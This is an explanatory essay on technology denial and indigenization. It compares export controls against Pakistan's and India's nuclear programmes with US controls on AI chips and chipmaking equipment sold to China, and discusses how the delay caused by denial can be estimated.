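# Technology denial and indigenization: from India's and Pakistan's nuclear programmes to China's AI chips

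## What technology denial is and how its delay is measured

Technology denial is the refusal by one or more supplier states to let another state obtain a technology. Governments have used it for decades against nuclear programmes and, since 2022, against China's purchases of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. The refused state often turns to indigenization, replacing foreign technology with equipment, materials and skills produced at home. When it has a working substitute some years later, both sides say their policy succeeded.

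Huawei, a current case, designs the Ascend processors, China's leading alternative to the American firm Nvidia's AI chips. Donald Trump's first administration tried to cut the company off from advanced chips. In October 2026 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told The New York Times to "pass on our thanks" to Trump. Stan (2026), in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, reports Ren's view that the crackdown made Huawei "a company of our own country". Huawei's chairman had already credited the American restrictions with the growth of China's chip supply chain, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*. But the former US official David Feith told senators in June 2026 that the controls had worked and that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban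 Affairs*).

Both men could be right, because Ren is talking about whether China has its own chip industry and Feith about how far that industry trails the leader. Neither says when China would have reached its present position if the United States had kept selling, and without that date nobody can tell how long the refusal delayed China.

### Refusing the product and refusing the machines

Product denial means refusing to supply a finished item, such as reactor fuel or an AI chip. Equipment denial means refusing to supply the machines, parts and know-how needed to make the item.

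India met product denial at Tarapur, an American-built nuclear power station near Bombay. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told parliament that the station's fuel required enriched uranium, which India did not produce (Lok Sabha, 1978). India asked for 19.8 tonnes in September 1978 and a similar amount a year later. The US government withheld the fuel while it pressed for broader safeguards against the spread of weapons, then agreed in May 1980 to sell it although India had conceded nothing, according to *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1980). The supply problem returned, and in July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as supplier, India's foreign minister told parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1982).

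Pakistan faced equipment denial in the same years. It was buying inverters, which supply motors with current at a chosen frequency. British officials believed it wanted them for a plant of gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inverters are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses, and the suppliers' control list did not cover such "gray area" purchases. Britain banned their export and asked other governments to do the same, according to a summary of a declassified cable at the Wilson Center.

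China faces both kinds at once. *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes US policy as denying China the most advanced AI chips and the means to make its own. The chips are processors such as Nvidia's. The best-known equipment refused to China is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light to print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government had already declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China when *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to go further.

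Product denial affects demand in the buyer's home market, while equipment denial affects supply. A Chinese data-centre operator that can buy an Nvidia chip has little reason to buy a weaker local one, so the local designer gets neither the revenue nor the experience that customers bring. If the Nvidia chip becomes unavailable, the operator has to buy from the local firm or go without. Product denial therefore gives the domestic substitute customers it lacked. Equipment denial does not redirect those customers, but it limits what the local factory can make for them. Feith distinguishes the two by timing, since finished chips give China computing power now and the machines let it make chips later.

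Khan and Flynn therefore recommended that democracies keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese factories would not capture the demand, but withhold the equipment needed to make them. They estimated that strict equipment controls would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%. The United States later withheld chips as well, which adds to the demand for Chinese substitutes while the equipment controls limit their supply.

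Equipment denial also creates demand for domestic equipment makers, one step further up the supply chain. Chinese factories imported good machines when they could. By late 2018 China was the second-largest importer of American chipmaking equipment, while its own firms made only about 2% of the world's supply. A supplier that denies equipment assumes that the machines are much harder to copy than the things they make. That assumption looked sound for EUV lithography, but it looked weak from the start for inverters. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office recognized in 1978 that Pakistan already had the technology to produce them, and that delay might be the best available outcome (Nonpro Archive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023)). The CIA was more pessimistic. A month after Britain approached other governments about the inverters, it warned that Pakistan "may succeed in acquiring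 the main missing components" for enrichment, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

### Fissile material and AI chips

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes two routes to it. A state can enrich uranium, raising the share of uranium-235, an isotope that is scarce in natural uranium. Or it can run a reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and then reprocess the used fuel to separate out the plutonium.

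Enrichment is especially hard to control because it has a civilian use. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains that most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, whereas most states have chosen not to reprocess their spent fuel. A state with reactors can therefore give a credible civilian reason for wanting centrifuges. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Pakistan's enrichment plant was based on centrifuge designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied while working in the Netherlands.

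An AI chip has fewer secrets in principle and far more suppliers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, divides it into three parts:

- The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, makes it. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading foundry.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea are leading makers. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is still building up its output.
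- The package holds everything together. Inside it the logic dies and the memory usually sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon carrying thousands of tiny wires between them. TSMC does this work for Nvidia too. Huawei depends on other manufacturing partners.

A state has to obtain all three parts in quantity, and a shortage of any one delays the finished chip. The list also helps in judging claims of indigenization. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean firms. The chip was designed in China and sold as a replacement for a denied American product, but the components that are hardest to make were foreign.

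### Delay and lag

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that export controls are not a complete solution but "have bought us some time", as quoted in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. This delay is the time between when the denied state would have reached a capability without denial and when it actually did.

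Delay = actual date − counterfactual date

Lag, which is distinct from delay, is how many years after the leader the denied state reaches the same level. It may have causes other than denial.

In an invented example, the leading country first makes a certain machine in 2000. In 2005, a second country asks to buy the tools for making it, but the world's only two suppliers refuse. The second country makes the machine on its own in 2016, but with the tools it would have done so in 2012. The delay caused by the refusal is four years. The lag behind the leading country is sixteen years, twelve of which would have existed even if the suppliers had sold the tools.

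Suppose also that if only one supplier had refused, the country could have bought inferior tools from the other and finished in 2014. Joint refusal then delayed the country by four years compared with free sale, but by only two compared with refusal by one supplier. The two-year figure is the one that should matter to an official deciding whether the second supplier should join the embargo. Any estimate of delay should therefore state the alternative it is measured against. The choice of alternative can matter a great deal. At Tarapur, for example, an American refusal could be nearly harmless to the power station if France was willing to supply it.

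Analysts cannot observe the 2012 date in this example, so they infer it from the programme's earlier pace, what it was trying to buy, or similar programmes elsewhere. They should therefore usually give the delay as a range. If 2010 and 2014 are both plausible, the delay is anywhere from two to six years. The next section examines the estimate of about two years for Pakistan, which depends on this kind of inference.

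Lag is much easier to observe than delay, which is probably why people so often quote it instead. Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind Nvidia, because the Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On arithmetic alone, Huawei has not yet matched that 2022 chip, so four years may understate the lag. But part of this lag predates the US restrictions on AI chips. In 2020, according to Khan and Flynn, SMIC could make small numbers of chips at 14 nanometres, a chipmaking generation half a decade behind the state of the art (smaller numbers mean denser transistors). Almost all other Chinese capacity was more than a decade behind. The Dutch refusal to supply EUV machines does not explain that earlier gap either, since Khan and Flynn expected it to stop Chinese factories only at 7 nanometres.

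A supplier may also have a goal other than delay. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a study from the Indian think tank Takshashila, Goswami points out that a government may want to stop a rival or to slow it just long enough to make it negotiate, and that a refusal should be judged by its own objective. At Tarapur, the objective was to get India to accept safeguards. India refused and still got the 1980 licence, so the denial failed by that measure, regardless of how it affected the fuel schedule.

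### Three errors in estimating delay

The most common error is to count a programme's own mistakes as delay. Suppose the invented country had planned to finish in 2010 but chose a bad design that added two years. An analyst who subtracts the planned date from the actual one gets six years and attributes all six to the embargo. The delay from the embargo is still four years, because the bad design would have added the other two even with foreign tools.

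Iraq is an example of how hard it can be to separate delay caused by incompetence from delay caused by denial. It began a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987, and according to Wood and colleagues the effort "floundered at first". It then recruited several disaffected German engineers and managed to test a modified version of an old European design just before the war of January 1991. Export controls should not get credit for all of the early floundering, but they should get some, because the Germans brought know-how, which is one of the things equipment denial withholds. Anyone estimating the delay should at least state how they divide it between the two causes. In chips, Khan and Flynn listed reasons why China would struggle to build its own toolmaking industry even without new controls, including poor allocation of money by central planners and a shortage of experienced engineers.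 Those handicaps would have slowed China even under free trade.

Another error is to look only at the states that went ahead. Suppose ten governments would like a bomb. Six never begin because they expect to be refused what they need and punished for trying. The other four want it badly enough to start anyway, and all eventually get it. A historian who studies only those four will conclude that pressure never works, although it stopped the other six. The delay formula cannot be applied to those six, because a state that never started has no actual date to put into it.

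Nicholas Miller makes this argument about American sanctions since the late 1970s in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He finds that they were ineffective at halting programmes already under way but deterred other states from starting. Reviewers of his later book, in a roundtable published by the international security forum ISSF, add that this effect is very hard to observe because leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to pursue the bomb. Sanctions are broader than technology denial, since they punish as well as withhold, but both have the same selection problem. The problem matters less for China's chips, where the question is about a single very large state that had started long before.

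The last error is to assume that denial caused the progress that followed it. Goswami writes that denying India nuclear technology "ended up building its strength", since India went on to master the whole fuel cycle at home. Yet he also says that the effort took decades and carried huge costs and delays that outside help could have reduced. These observations can both be true, but a claim that denial strengthened India needs a counterfactual just as much as a claim that it caused delay. With foreign help, a determined India might have built much of the same industry sooner.

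Huawei's thanks to Washington have the same weakness. China's share of world chipmaking capacity had already risen from 8% in 2007 to about 15% by 2020, and its government was planning to spend $150 billion on the industry over ten years, according to Khan and Flynn. Only part of the more recent switch to local suppliers is clearly an effect of denial. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers of older types of chip are hedging against future controls, but are also responding to government mandates and increasingly competitive domestic products.

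Feith makes the strongest version of this objection. He notes that China came to dominate or supply for itself high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls on any of them, and concludes that controls cannot be what drives its self-reliance. These examples show that China can indigenize without being denied a technology, but not that denial adds nothing in chips, where until recently Chinese buyers could get a better foreign product and mostly preferred it. Settling that question would require comparing how fast Chinese chipmaking improved before and after the controls, allowing for the money the state was going to spend anyway.

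## How the denial of components slowed Pakistan's uranium enrichment

In August 1981 Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimated that blocked exports had set back Pakistan's uranium enrichment by about two years. His agency had organized most of the blocking, and he gave no calculation to support the estimate. Its credibility depends partly on how Pakistan bought its equipment and what it could do when a government stopped a sale.

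### The French plant and the Dutch designs

In January 1972, a month after Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered the country's nuclear scientists and told them to produce a bomb in three years, according to Perkovich's *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* (2006). Pakistan had few trained engineers, so it planned to learn from foreign suppliers. In 1973 it hired a Belgian firm to build a small reprocessing plant and was negotiating with France for an industrial one at Chashma. The head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission told Perkovich years later that Pakistan had aimed to learn from the foreign plant and then build a separate one at home for the bomb. Perkovich suspects that Pakistan would also have diverted plutonium from the French plant if it could have got away with it.

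India's 1974 nuclear test made exporters warier. France began to insist on safeguards, the international inspections meant to keep civilian material out of weapons, and Pakistan accepted them in March 1976. The Ford administration still wanted Pakistan to drop its contract with France and offered it attack aircraft in exchange. Canada announced that it would stop supplying fuel to the Karachi power reactor. President Carter cut off development aid in September 1977 without announcing it.

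France then proposed altering the plant so that its product would be useless for weapons. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, refused. The French government concluded from his refusal that he wanted a bomb, according to a history cited in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). France withdrew, and Pakistan announced the cancellation in August 1978.

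Pakistan tried to finish the Chashma reprocessing plant on its own. A source in the French president's office told American diplomats that Pakistan had made inquiries in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. Two French civil engineers stayed at the site and reported to Paris. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* cites a later description of the plant as an "empty shell", and it remained one for decades. In 1975 US intelligence had judged that Pakistan could have a plutonium weapon as early as 1978 if it had a reprocessing plant, but in 1978 it had neither the plant nor a weapon.

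But Pakistan had begun working on uranium enrichment more than two years before France withdrew. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who copied centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, had written to Bhutto in 1974 to offer his services, and he came home in January 1976 to lead an enrichment programme. The French cancellation therefore cannot have caused the turn to centrifuges, but the slow negotiations and the general tightening of export controls after 1974 probably contributed to it by making the plutonium route look longer.

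Chashma also distracted the people trying to stop the bomb. In April 1978 the CIA wrote that if the French deal collapsed, the odds of a Pakistani explosive programme would "sharply diminish", and that even a crude device was probably many years away. Its analysts considered plutonium but not enrichment. By then Khan's buyers had made good progress in acquiring parts for a centrifuge plant at Kahuta.

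### How Britain and the United States blocked purchases

British customs officials noticed in 1978 that Pakistan was buying components. One supplier was the American firm Emerson Electric, whose British operation sold inverters, the power supplies that centrifuges need. Britain stopped one sale through an intermediary, but its export ban came too late to halt an earlier shipment. Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the inverters.

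In November 1978, while Britain was asking other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to match its ban, the United States sent 12 of them a démarche, or formal diplomatic request. It dealt mainly with Chashma but also mentioned the inverters and secret intelligence that Pakistan was working on a weapon design. It was the first of about 300 American démarches over the next three years.

A typical case began when an intelligence agency learned that a Pakistani buyer had placed an order. Officials at ACDA and the State Department, who were in daily contact with the agencies, used the information to draft a request to stop the sale, and an American embassy delivered it to the supplier's government. That government then had to find grounds for stopping the sale, which was often awkward because most requests concerned goods that its existing export commitments did not clearly cover.

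If the government did act, the buyer was delayed but might still get the goods by going to a company in another country or ordering through a front. Pakistan set up cover organizations at home and in Europe, Canada and the Middle East. It also used embassies and false end users, according to a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that was reviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

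Pakistan could also buy smaller parts. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2006) compares export controls to a filter that officials set to catch particular components. A filter set to catch complete machines lets their parts through, and Khan had brought home lists of the companies that made those parts. Finally, Pakistan could make the item itself, as it did with inverters.

American officials wanted Pakistan to make components itself because they expected this to be slow. One of the campaign's three stated objectives was to force the Pakistanis "to manufacture items themselves rather than buy them to specification". The officials thought Pakistan so short of engineers that every part it made at home would take people away from other work.

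The system was weak at its first step because supplier governments wanted evidence before they would offend an exporter, and sharing evidence could expose its source. The CIA worried that a démarche would show Pakistan how much American intelligence knew about its purchases. British diplomats suspected that Sweden would not extend its controls unless they gave it more specific information.

West Germany was the most important of the reluctant governments. Its diplomat Hans-Werner Schlautenberger, who received the November 1978 démarche, doubted that Pakistan had such intentions and worried about headlines announcing a German-American nuclear boycott. He was confident that his country had "more than adequate controls over exports", but Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. West German officials also did not want to risk export business. The government tightened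 its control of inverters only after several American approaches during 1979, and agreed to refuse zirconium tubes only after another démarche in April 1980. Norway was cooperative but still took a year to reject a Pakistani request for zirconium manufacturing equipment.

### The two-year estimate

The estimate comes from *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981), a short secret paper for the intelligence community's working group on nuclear proliferation. Williamson called the campaign "relatively successful" against a "limited set of objectives", and his findings varied widely between parts of the programme.

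| Part of the programme | Effect of the denials, as of August 1981 |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Delay of approximately two years |
| Reprocessing | Harder to assess, probably a shorter delay |
| Making reactor fuel outside safeguards | Virtually halted for lack of a zirconium alloy |
| Computers | Availability still a problem |
| Fuel-making equipment and uranium conversion | No serious impediment |

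He also wrote that the roundabout purchasing had "substantially increased" the cost of critical components, but he gave no figure.

His evidence is a list of blocked orders. Between February and April 1979, American information enabled France to stop the company Calorstat from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge parts that Pakistan had ordered. Shortly before he wrote, Switzerland had seized about 500 centrifuge rotors, the first instalment of an order for some 6,500. An enrichment plant needs many identical machines, so losing most of an order for thousands of parts is a setback, even if the thousand that got through gave Pakistani engineers something to copy.

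Williamson did not explain how these cases add up to two years. He did not say when Pakistan had planned to finish, when he now expected it to, or how long it had needed to replace each lost order. His agency, ACDA, was also judging its own work. The working group had asked the State Department's intelligence bureau for the paper, but ACDA took over the job because it had initiated nearly all the démarches.

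There are still some reasons to trust him. He was writing in secret for intelligence analysts who followed the same programme and could have caught a gross exaggeration. He also wrote that the controls had barely affected some parts of the programme, which someone merely defending a budget would not have admitted.

Williamson's two-year estimate covers only the delay that the campaign, together with tighter American controls, added to existing restrictions. Exporting states already had a list of specifically nuclear equipment that they would not ship without safeguards, and the démarches mostly concerned goods outside that list or at its edge. The delay would have been longer compared with unrestricted sales.

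### Checking it against the dates

The CIA was much less hopeful when the campaign began. In December 1978 it warned that Pakistan might get the main missing components. In January 1979 it gave a stronger warning that Pakistan had probably acquired all the technology critical to running the plant, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work.

Two years is more than marginal, so the two agencies did disagree. But the CIA wrote before France stopped the Calorstat order and the Swiss seizure took place. Williamson was also asking how soon Pakistan could get a working plant, while the CIA was concerned mainly with whether it could get one at all, and was right about that.

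A better test is whether the expected date of the bomb moved. American officials forecast several times when Pakistan would have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The later forecasts appear in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* and in Burr (2015), *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*.

| Date of the assessment | Source | When Pakistan would have enough material |
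|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | US intelligence | In time for a test in 1983, more likely 1984 |
| June 1981 | State Department intelligence | Probably not until 1983 |
| July 1984 | CIA officer's "best technical estimate" | Mid-1986 at the earliest |
| June 1986 | ACDA's director | Already enriching to the level needed for one or more devices |

The second row is hard to reconcile with Williamson's claim. If the campaign had delayed Pakistan by two years since late 1978, the forecast should have moved from 1983 or 1984 to about 1985 or 1986, but it was unchanged two months before he wrote. Perhaps the forecasters of 1979 had already allowed for the denials, or perhaps Williamson was counting from an earlier target that he did not state. Or the State Department's analysts may not have believed in the delay.

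By 1984, however, the forecast date had slipped to 1986, two or three years later than the original, which fits Williamson's figure quite well. But David Albright, a historian of the Khan network whom the National Security Archive cites, thinks that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983. If he is right, the programme met the 1979 forecast.

The démarches would not account for all of a delay past the forecast dates, either. Khan had not obtained every Dutch design, and his team had to solve some serious mechanical problems by itself, which took time whether or not France and Switzerland stopped any shipments. The forecasts were also uncertain. The CIA's estimate changed within nine months from "many years away" to a plant possibly running by 1982.

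Pakistan's continued search for foreign inverters is further evidence of a real delay. Its agents were still trying to buy inverters abroad in 1982, and in 1984 ACDA was worried about Turkey's lax controls on them. If Pakistan had learned to make inverters years earlier, its own were probably too few or not good enough, as the Americans had hoped.

The denial of components seems to have delayed Pakistan's enrichment by several months to about two years. The two-year figure is plausible, but the surviving documents do not establish it, and it should be attributed to the agency that ran the campaign.

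### What Chinese help changes

Slower enrichment did not necessarily delay Pakistan's bomb, because China was also helping. Bhutto and Mao Zedong agreed on nuclear cooperation when they met in 1976, according to a 2009 Washington Post investigation summarized in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). China eventually supplied a weapon design, 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and uranium in the form that enrichment plants process. In return, Pakistan helped with China's lagging enrichment programme.

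Much of this rests on Khan's own account, and he had reasons to make himself look important. But American documents partly support him. In a June 1983 paper, the State Department was confident that China had helped Pakistan produce fissile material and thought China might also have helped with weapon design, according to a National Security Archive collection (2004).

Washington did not anticipate China's help to Pakistan when it planned the campaign. In November 1978 the State Department told Britain that it did not believe China would help Pakistan get a nuclear capability, and it put off even telling Beijing about its concerns. A senior official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was still giving similar assurances in September 1979. Washington sent its démarches mostly to Western Europe, where the centrifuge suppliers were, and these could not stop China from giving Pakistan material.

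If the Chinese uranium reached Pakistan before Kahuta had produced enough of its own, Pakistan could have had the material for a first weapon while its centrifuges were still behind schedule. The two-year delay in enrichment would then have delayed the first bomb by less than two years, or not at all. It would still have mattered for later weapons, because Pakistan would have needed Kahuta's output once the Chinese uranium ran out.

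China was a poor substitute for the European firms as a supplier of centrifuge technology, because it was learning that technology from Pakistan. A Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enrichment equipment, but only in 1995. Chinese help therefore weakens the claim that the démarches delayed the bomb more than it weakens Williamson's narrower claim about enrichment.

The démarches do not seem to have driven Pakistan to China, since they began two years after the meeting with Mao. Bhutto later hinted that he had asked for Chinese nuclear help as early as 1965, and the two countries had a common rival in India. China would probably have helped even if European companies had kept selling to Pakistan. If so, its help was not a reaction to the campaign, and any estimate of Pakistan's progress without the campaign should include it.

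### Aid, Afghanistan and the tests

Stopping shipments could slow Pakistan's programme, but only the country's leaders could end it, and the United States used aid to try to persuade them. It had restored assistance in October 1978, after the French cancellation, on the stated assumption that Pakistan did not intend to develop a nuclear capability. In April 1979 it cut aid again under the Symington amendment, a law aimed at countries that import enrichment equipment without safeguards, but Zia continued the programme.

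The allies would not add much pressure. Carter's nonproliferation envoy, Gerard Smith, toured European capitals in November 1979 and reported "little enthusiasm" for the American position. The French said they had done enough by giving up the Chashma contract. The British thought a solution had to come through India.

The American retreat began some months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the event usually blamed for it. Burr (2019), in *Maintain Impediments*, finds that by the middle of 1979 the Carter administration was already deciding that it would respond toughly only to a nuclear test. The invasion made this position much easier to justify, because the United States now needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue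 aside for the time being.

Carter offered Zia $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration offered billions, along with F-16 fighters, and Congress waived the Symington sanctions. The Congressional Research Service puts American military and economic aid during the 1980s at about $600 million a year.

The démarches continued. In *Pakistan's Bomb*, a review of three books on the subject, Hibbs (2008) describes his files of American cables from 1978 to the late 1980s, in which a dozen embassies pressed foreign governments to tighten controls on enrichment equipment. The United States was therefore raising the price of Pakistan's centrifuge parts while subsidizing the government that paid for them. The aid was for other purposes, but it presumably made the higher prices easier to afford.

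It also made American threats hard to believe. In 1982 the envoy Vernon Walters confronted Zia with evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering weapon components abroad. Zia denied it and promised that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear weapon. By November Secretary of State George Shultz was writing of "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances. In 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia asking him to keep enrichment to 5%, a level suitable for power reactors but not for weapons. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the letter to say that aid would stop if Pakistan went higher, but Reagan sent it without an explicit threat. Pakistan later enriched uranium above 5%.

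Prosecuting smugglers could strain US relations with Pakistan. In 1984, US customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani, for trying to smuggle out of the country devices that could be used to trigger nuclear weapons. A plea bargain led only to his deportation. An official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later conceded that the State Department might not have pushed harder "for fear of upsetting US-Pakistani relations".

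In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear device. The administration had supported this version to head off a stricter one, which would also have required him to certify that Pakistan was not developing a weapon. The president made the certification each year through 1989. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush said he could no longer do so, and most aid stopped.

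Perkovich calls the cut-off "too little too late" because he thinks Pakistan had a rudimentary weapon capability by 1987. The cut-off did not reverse the programme. Hibbs found that Pakistan was still building a reactor at Khushab in 1994 to produce plutonium for weapons, and Western officials believed China was helping. Perkovich thinks the cut-off also did some harm, because Pakistani officials who had watched Washington tolerate the programme for a decade lost whatever respect they had for nonproliferation rules. In his view, they therefore had little reason to worry about Khan's later sales to other states.

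Hibbs doubts that steadier pressure would have stopped Pakistan from building the bomb. The United States shut down secret nuclear work in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s, but both depended entirely on American protection. Pakistan did not, and its leaders saw the bomb as their answer to a stronger India. An earlier and more consistent threat to cut aid might have delayed the programme further, particularly before Kahuta was producing enriched uranium, but it would have had to outweigh their fear of India.

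The delay to Pakistan's programme should be measured up to the point when the country became able to build a nuclear weapon, about a decade before it tested in May 1998. Those tests followed India's that month, so their timing does not show when Pakistan gained the capability. Its foreign minister, Agha Shahi, reportedly told American officials in 1979 that what counted was having the capability, not using it.

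## How India replaced the reactors, rocket engines and supercomputers it was refused

India's 1974 nuclear test complicated Pakistan's purchases and also ended much of the foreign help that India's own reactors depended on. Over the next two decades, suppliers refused India a large American computer and the know-how for a Russian rocket engine. India replaced the computer in about three years and the engine in about twenty. It is harder to say how long India took to replace the help with its reactors, because it had already learned part of what it needed before that help ended.

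| | Reactors | Rocket engine | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What suppliers refused | Canadian help from 1974, American fuel on and off from 1974, almost all nuclear trade from 1992 | The technology for making a Russian cryogenic engine, 1993 | A large Cray computer, late 1980s |
| What India already had | A working Canadian-designed power reactor, a second under construction, and plutonium | Satellite launchers with solid and liquid fuel | Programmers and engineers, but no supercomputer industry |
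| What India built | Heavy-water reactors of 220, 540 and 700 megawatts | A cryogenic upper stage | The PARAM 8000 |
| When it first worked | 1983 | January 2014 | 1991 |
| What India still imported | Heavy water, enriched fuel and, after 2008, natural uranium | Finished Russian engines | Processors |

### Foreign help before the 1974 test

India set out to build its own reactors long before other countries refused to sell it any. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded the programme in the 1940s, wanted India to master the whole fuel cycle, but he took foreign help wherever he could get it. In *Ploughshares and Swords*, Sarkar (2022) describes how India dealt with many foreign agencies and companies at once to preserve its freedom of action. The programme's leaders also deliberately obscured which technologies were for development and which were for weapons.

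In 1964 India chose the pressurized heavy-water reactor as the type it would build in numbers, ten years before it had to copy the design. A reactor of this kind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium, so reactors that use it need enriched fuel. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, India picked the design because it needed no enrichment and had pressure tubes instead of one huge steel vessel, which put it within reach of Indian industry.

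Canada and India built the first of these reactors together in Rajasthan, and it started up in 1972. By then the American company General Electric had built the two reactors at Tarapur. Canada had also supplied CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States had provided nearly 20 tonnes of heavy water for it, according to Anderson's *Slow Release*. Many Indian physicists and engineers trained at Canada's Chalk River laboratory.

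CIRUS made the plutonium for the device that India exploded in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. To stay within its promise of peaceful use, India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, like those the superpowers had set off to dig lakes or release natural gas. The Americans had told India as early as 1967 that they saw no difference between such a device and a bomb.

India's ambassador in Washington, T. N. Kaul, said that India had used "hundred percent its own technology, material and personnel" for its nuclear device. Indians did design and build the device, but *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India* (Tellis, 2024) points out that Canada supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, the United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, and foreigners helped with the plant that separated the plutonium.

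### Canada's departure and the fuel for Tarapur

Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India at once. But early in 1975, while exporters were starting to organize the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), Canada was negotiating with India to resume cooperation and had not told its allies. Anderson found that only a modest split in the Canadian cabinet stopped the talks.

The United States reacted more mildly. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told American diplomats to keep their response low-key, and officials avoided mentioning the heavy water in CIRUS. They had some trouble confirming that it was American, and after searching in Washington they found the evidence in a cupboard at the US embassy in Delhi.

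Kissinger suspended fuel for Tarapur until India gave further assurances that it would not use the fuel in bombs. In an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, Myron Kratzer, who handled the case at the State Department, recalled that India gave the assurances and the department wanted to resume shipments. But Congress had just transferred export licensing to the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the administration could not instruct. Members of the public intervened against an export licence for the first time, and the commission heard the case for weeks before approving the licence. In 1978 Congress required stricter conditions in all American nuclear agreements, which led to the disputed licence of 1980 and the French takeover of supply.

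Tarapur kept running after the United States refused to supply it with fuel, and the refusal seems to have reduced its electricity output only a little. France and China supplied fuel during the 1980s and 1990s, and Russia did so from 2001. Russia declined to send more in late 2004, citing the NSG's rules, but reversed that decision in March 2006. India did have to lower the reactors' rated power from 200 to 150 megawatts each, but because of recurrent technical trouble.

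It also left a dispute over the spent fuel, from which India wanted to extract plutonium. India held that once the agreement expired in 1993, it could use this plutonium for anything, including weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), an American brief, rejected that claim and argued that Washington could still suspend deliveries through France.

India went 30 years without American nuclear trade but only 15 without that of most other suppliers, according to Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*. Indian accounts often describe 34 years of nuclear isolation, from 1974 to 2008. The break with most other suppliers was shorter because it resulted from a rule that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted only in 1992, after years of inactivity. The rule made sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, known as full-scope safeguards, according to Sood (2018),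 in *India and non-proliferation export control regimes*. Before that, a supplier could sell India a reactor if India allowed inspection of that reactor alone.

The Soviet Union used this freedom, selling India heavy water from 1976 and agreeing in 1988 to build two large reactors at Kudankulam. The NSG's rules allowed its members to make these sales. Goswami attributes Russian help to a loophole left by Russia's absence from the group, but Sood lists the Soviet Union among its seven founders.

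### Building reactors without Canada

The second Rajasthan reactor, a copy of the first, started up in 1980, eight years after the original. Two largely Indian-built reactors followed at Madras in 1983 and 1985, and then a standardized series that began at Narora. Tellis credits Indian engineers with redesigning the reactor core assemblies and cooling systems and enlarging the design from 220 megawatts to 540 and then 700.

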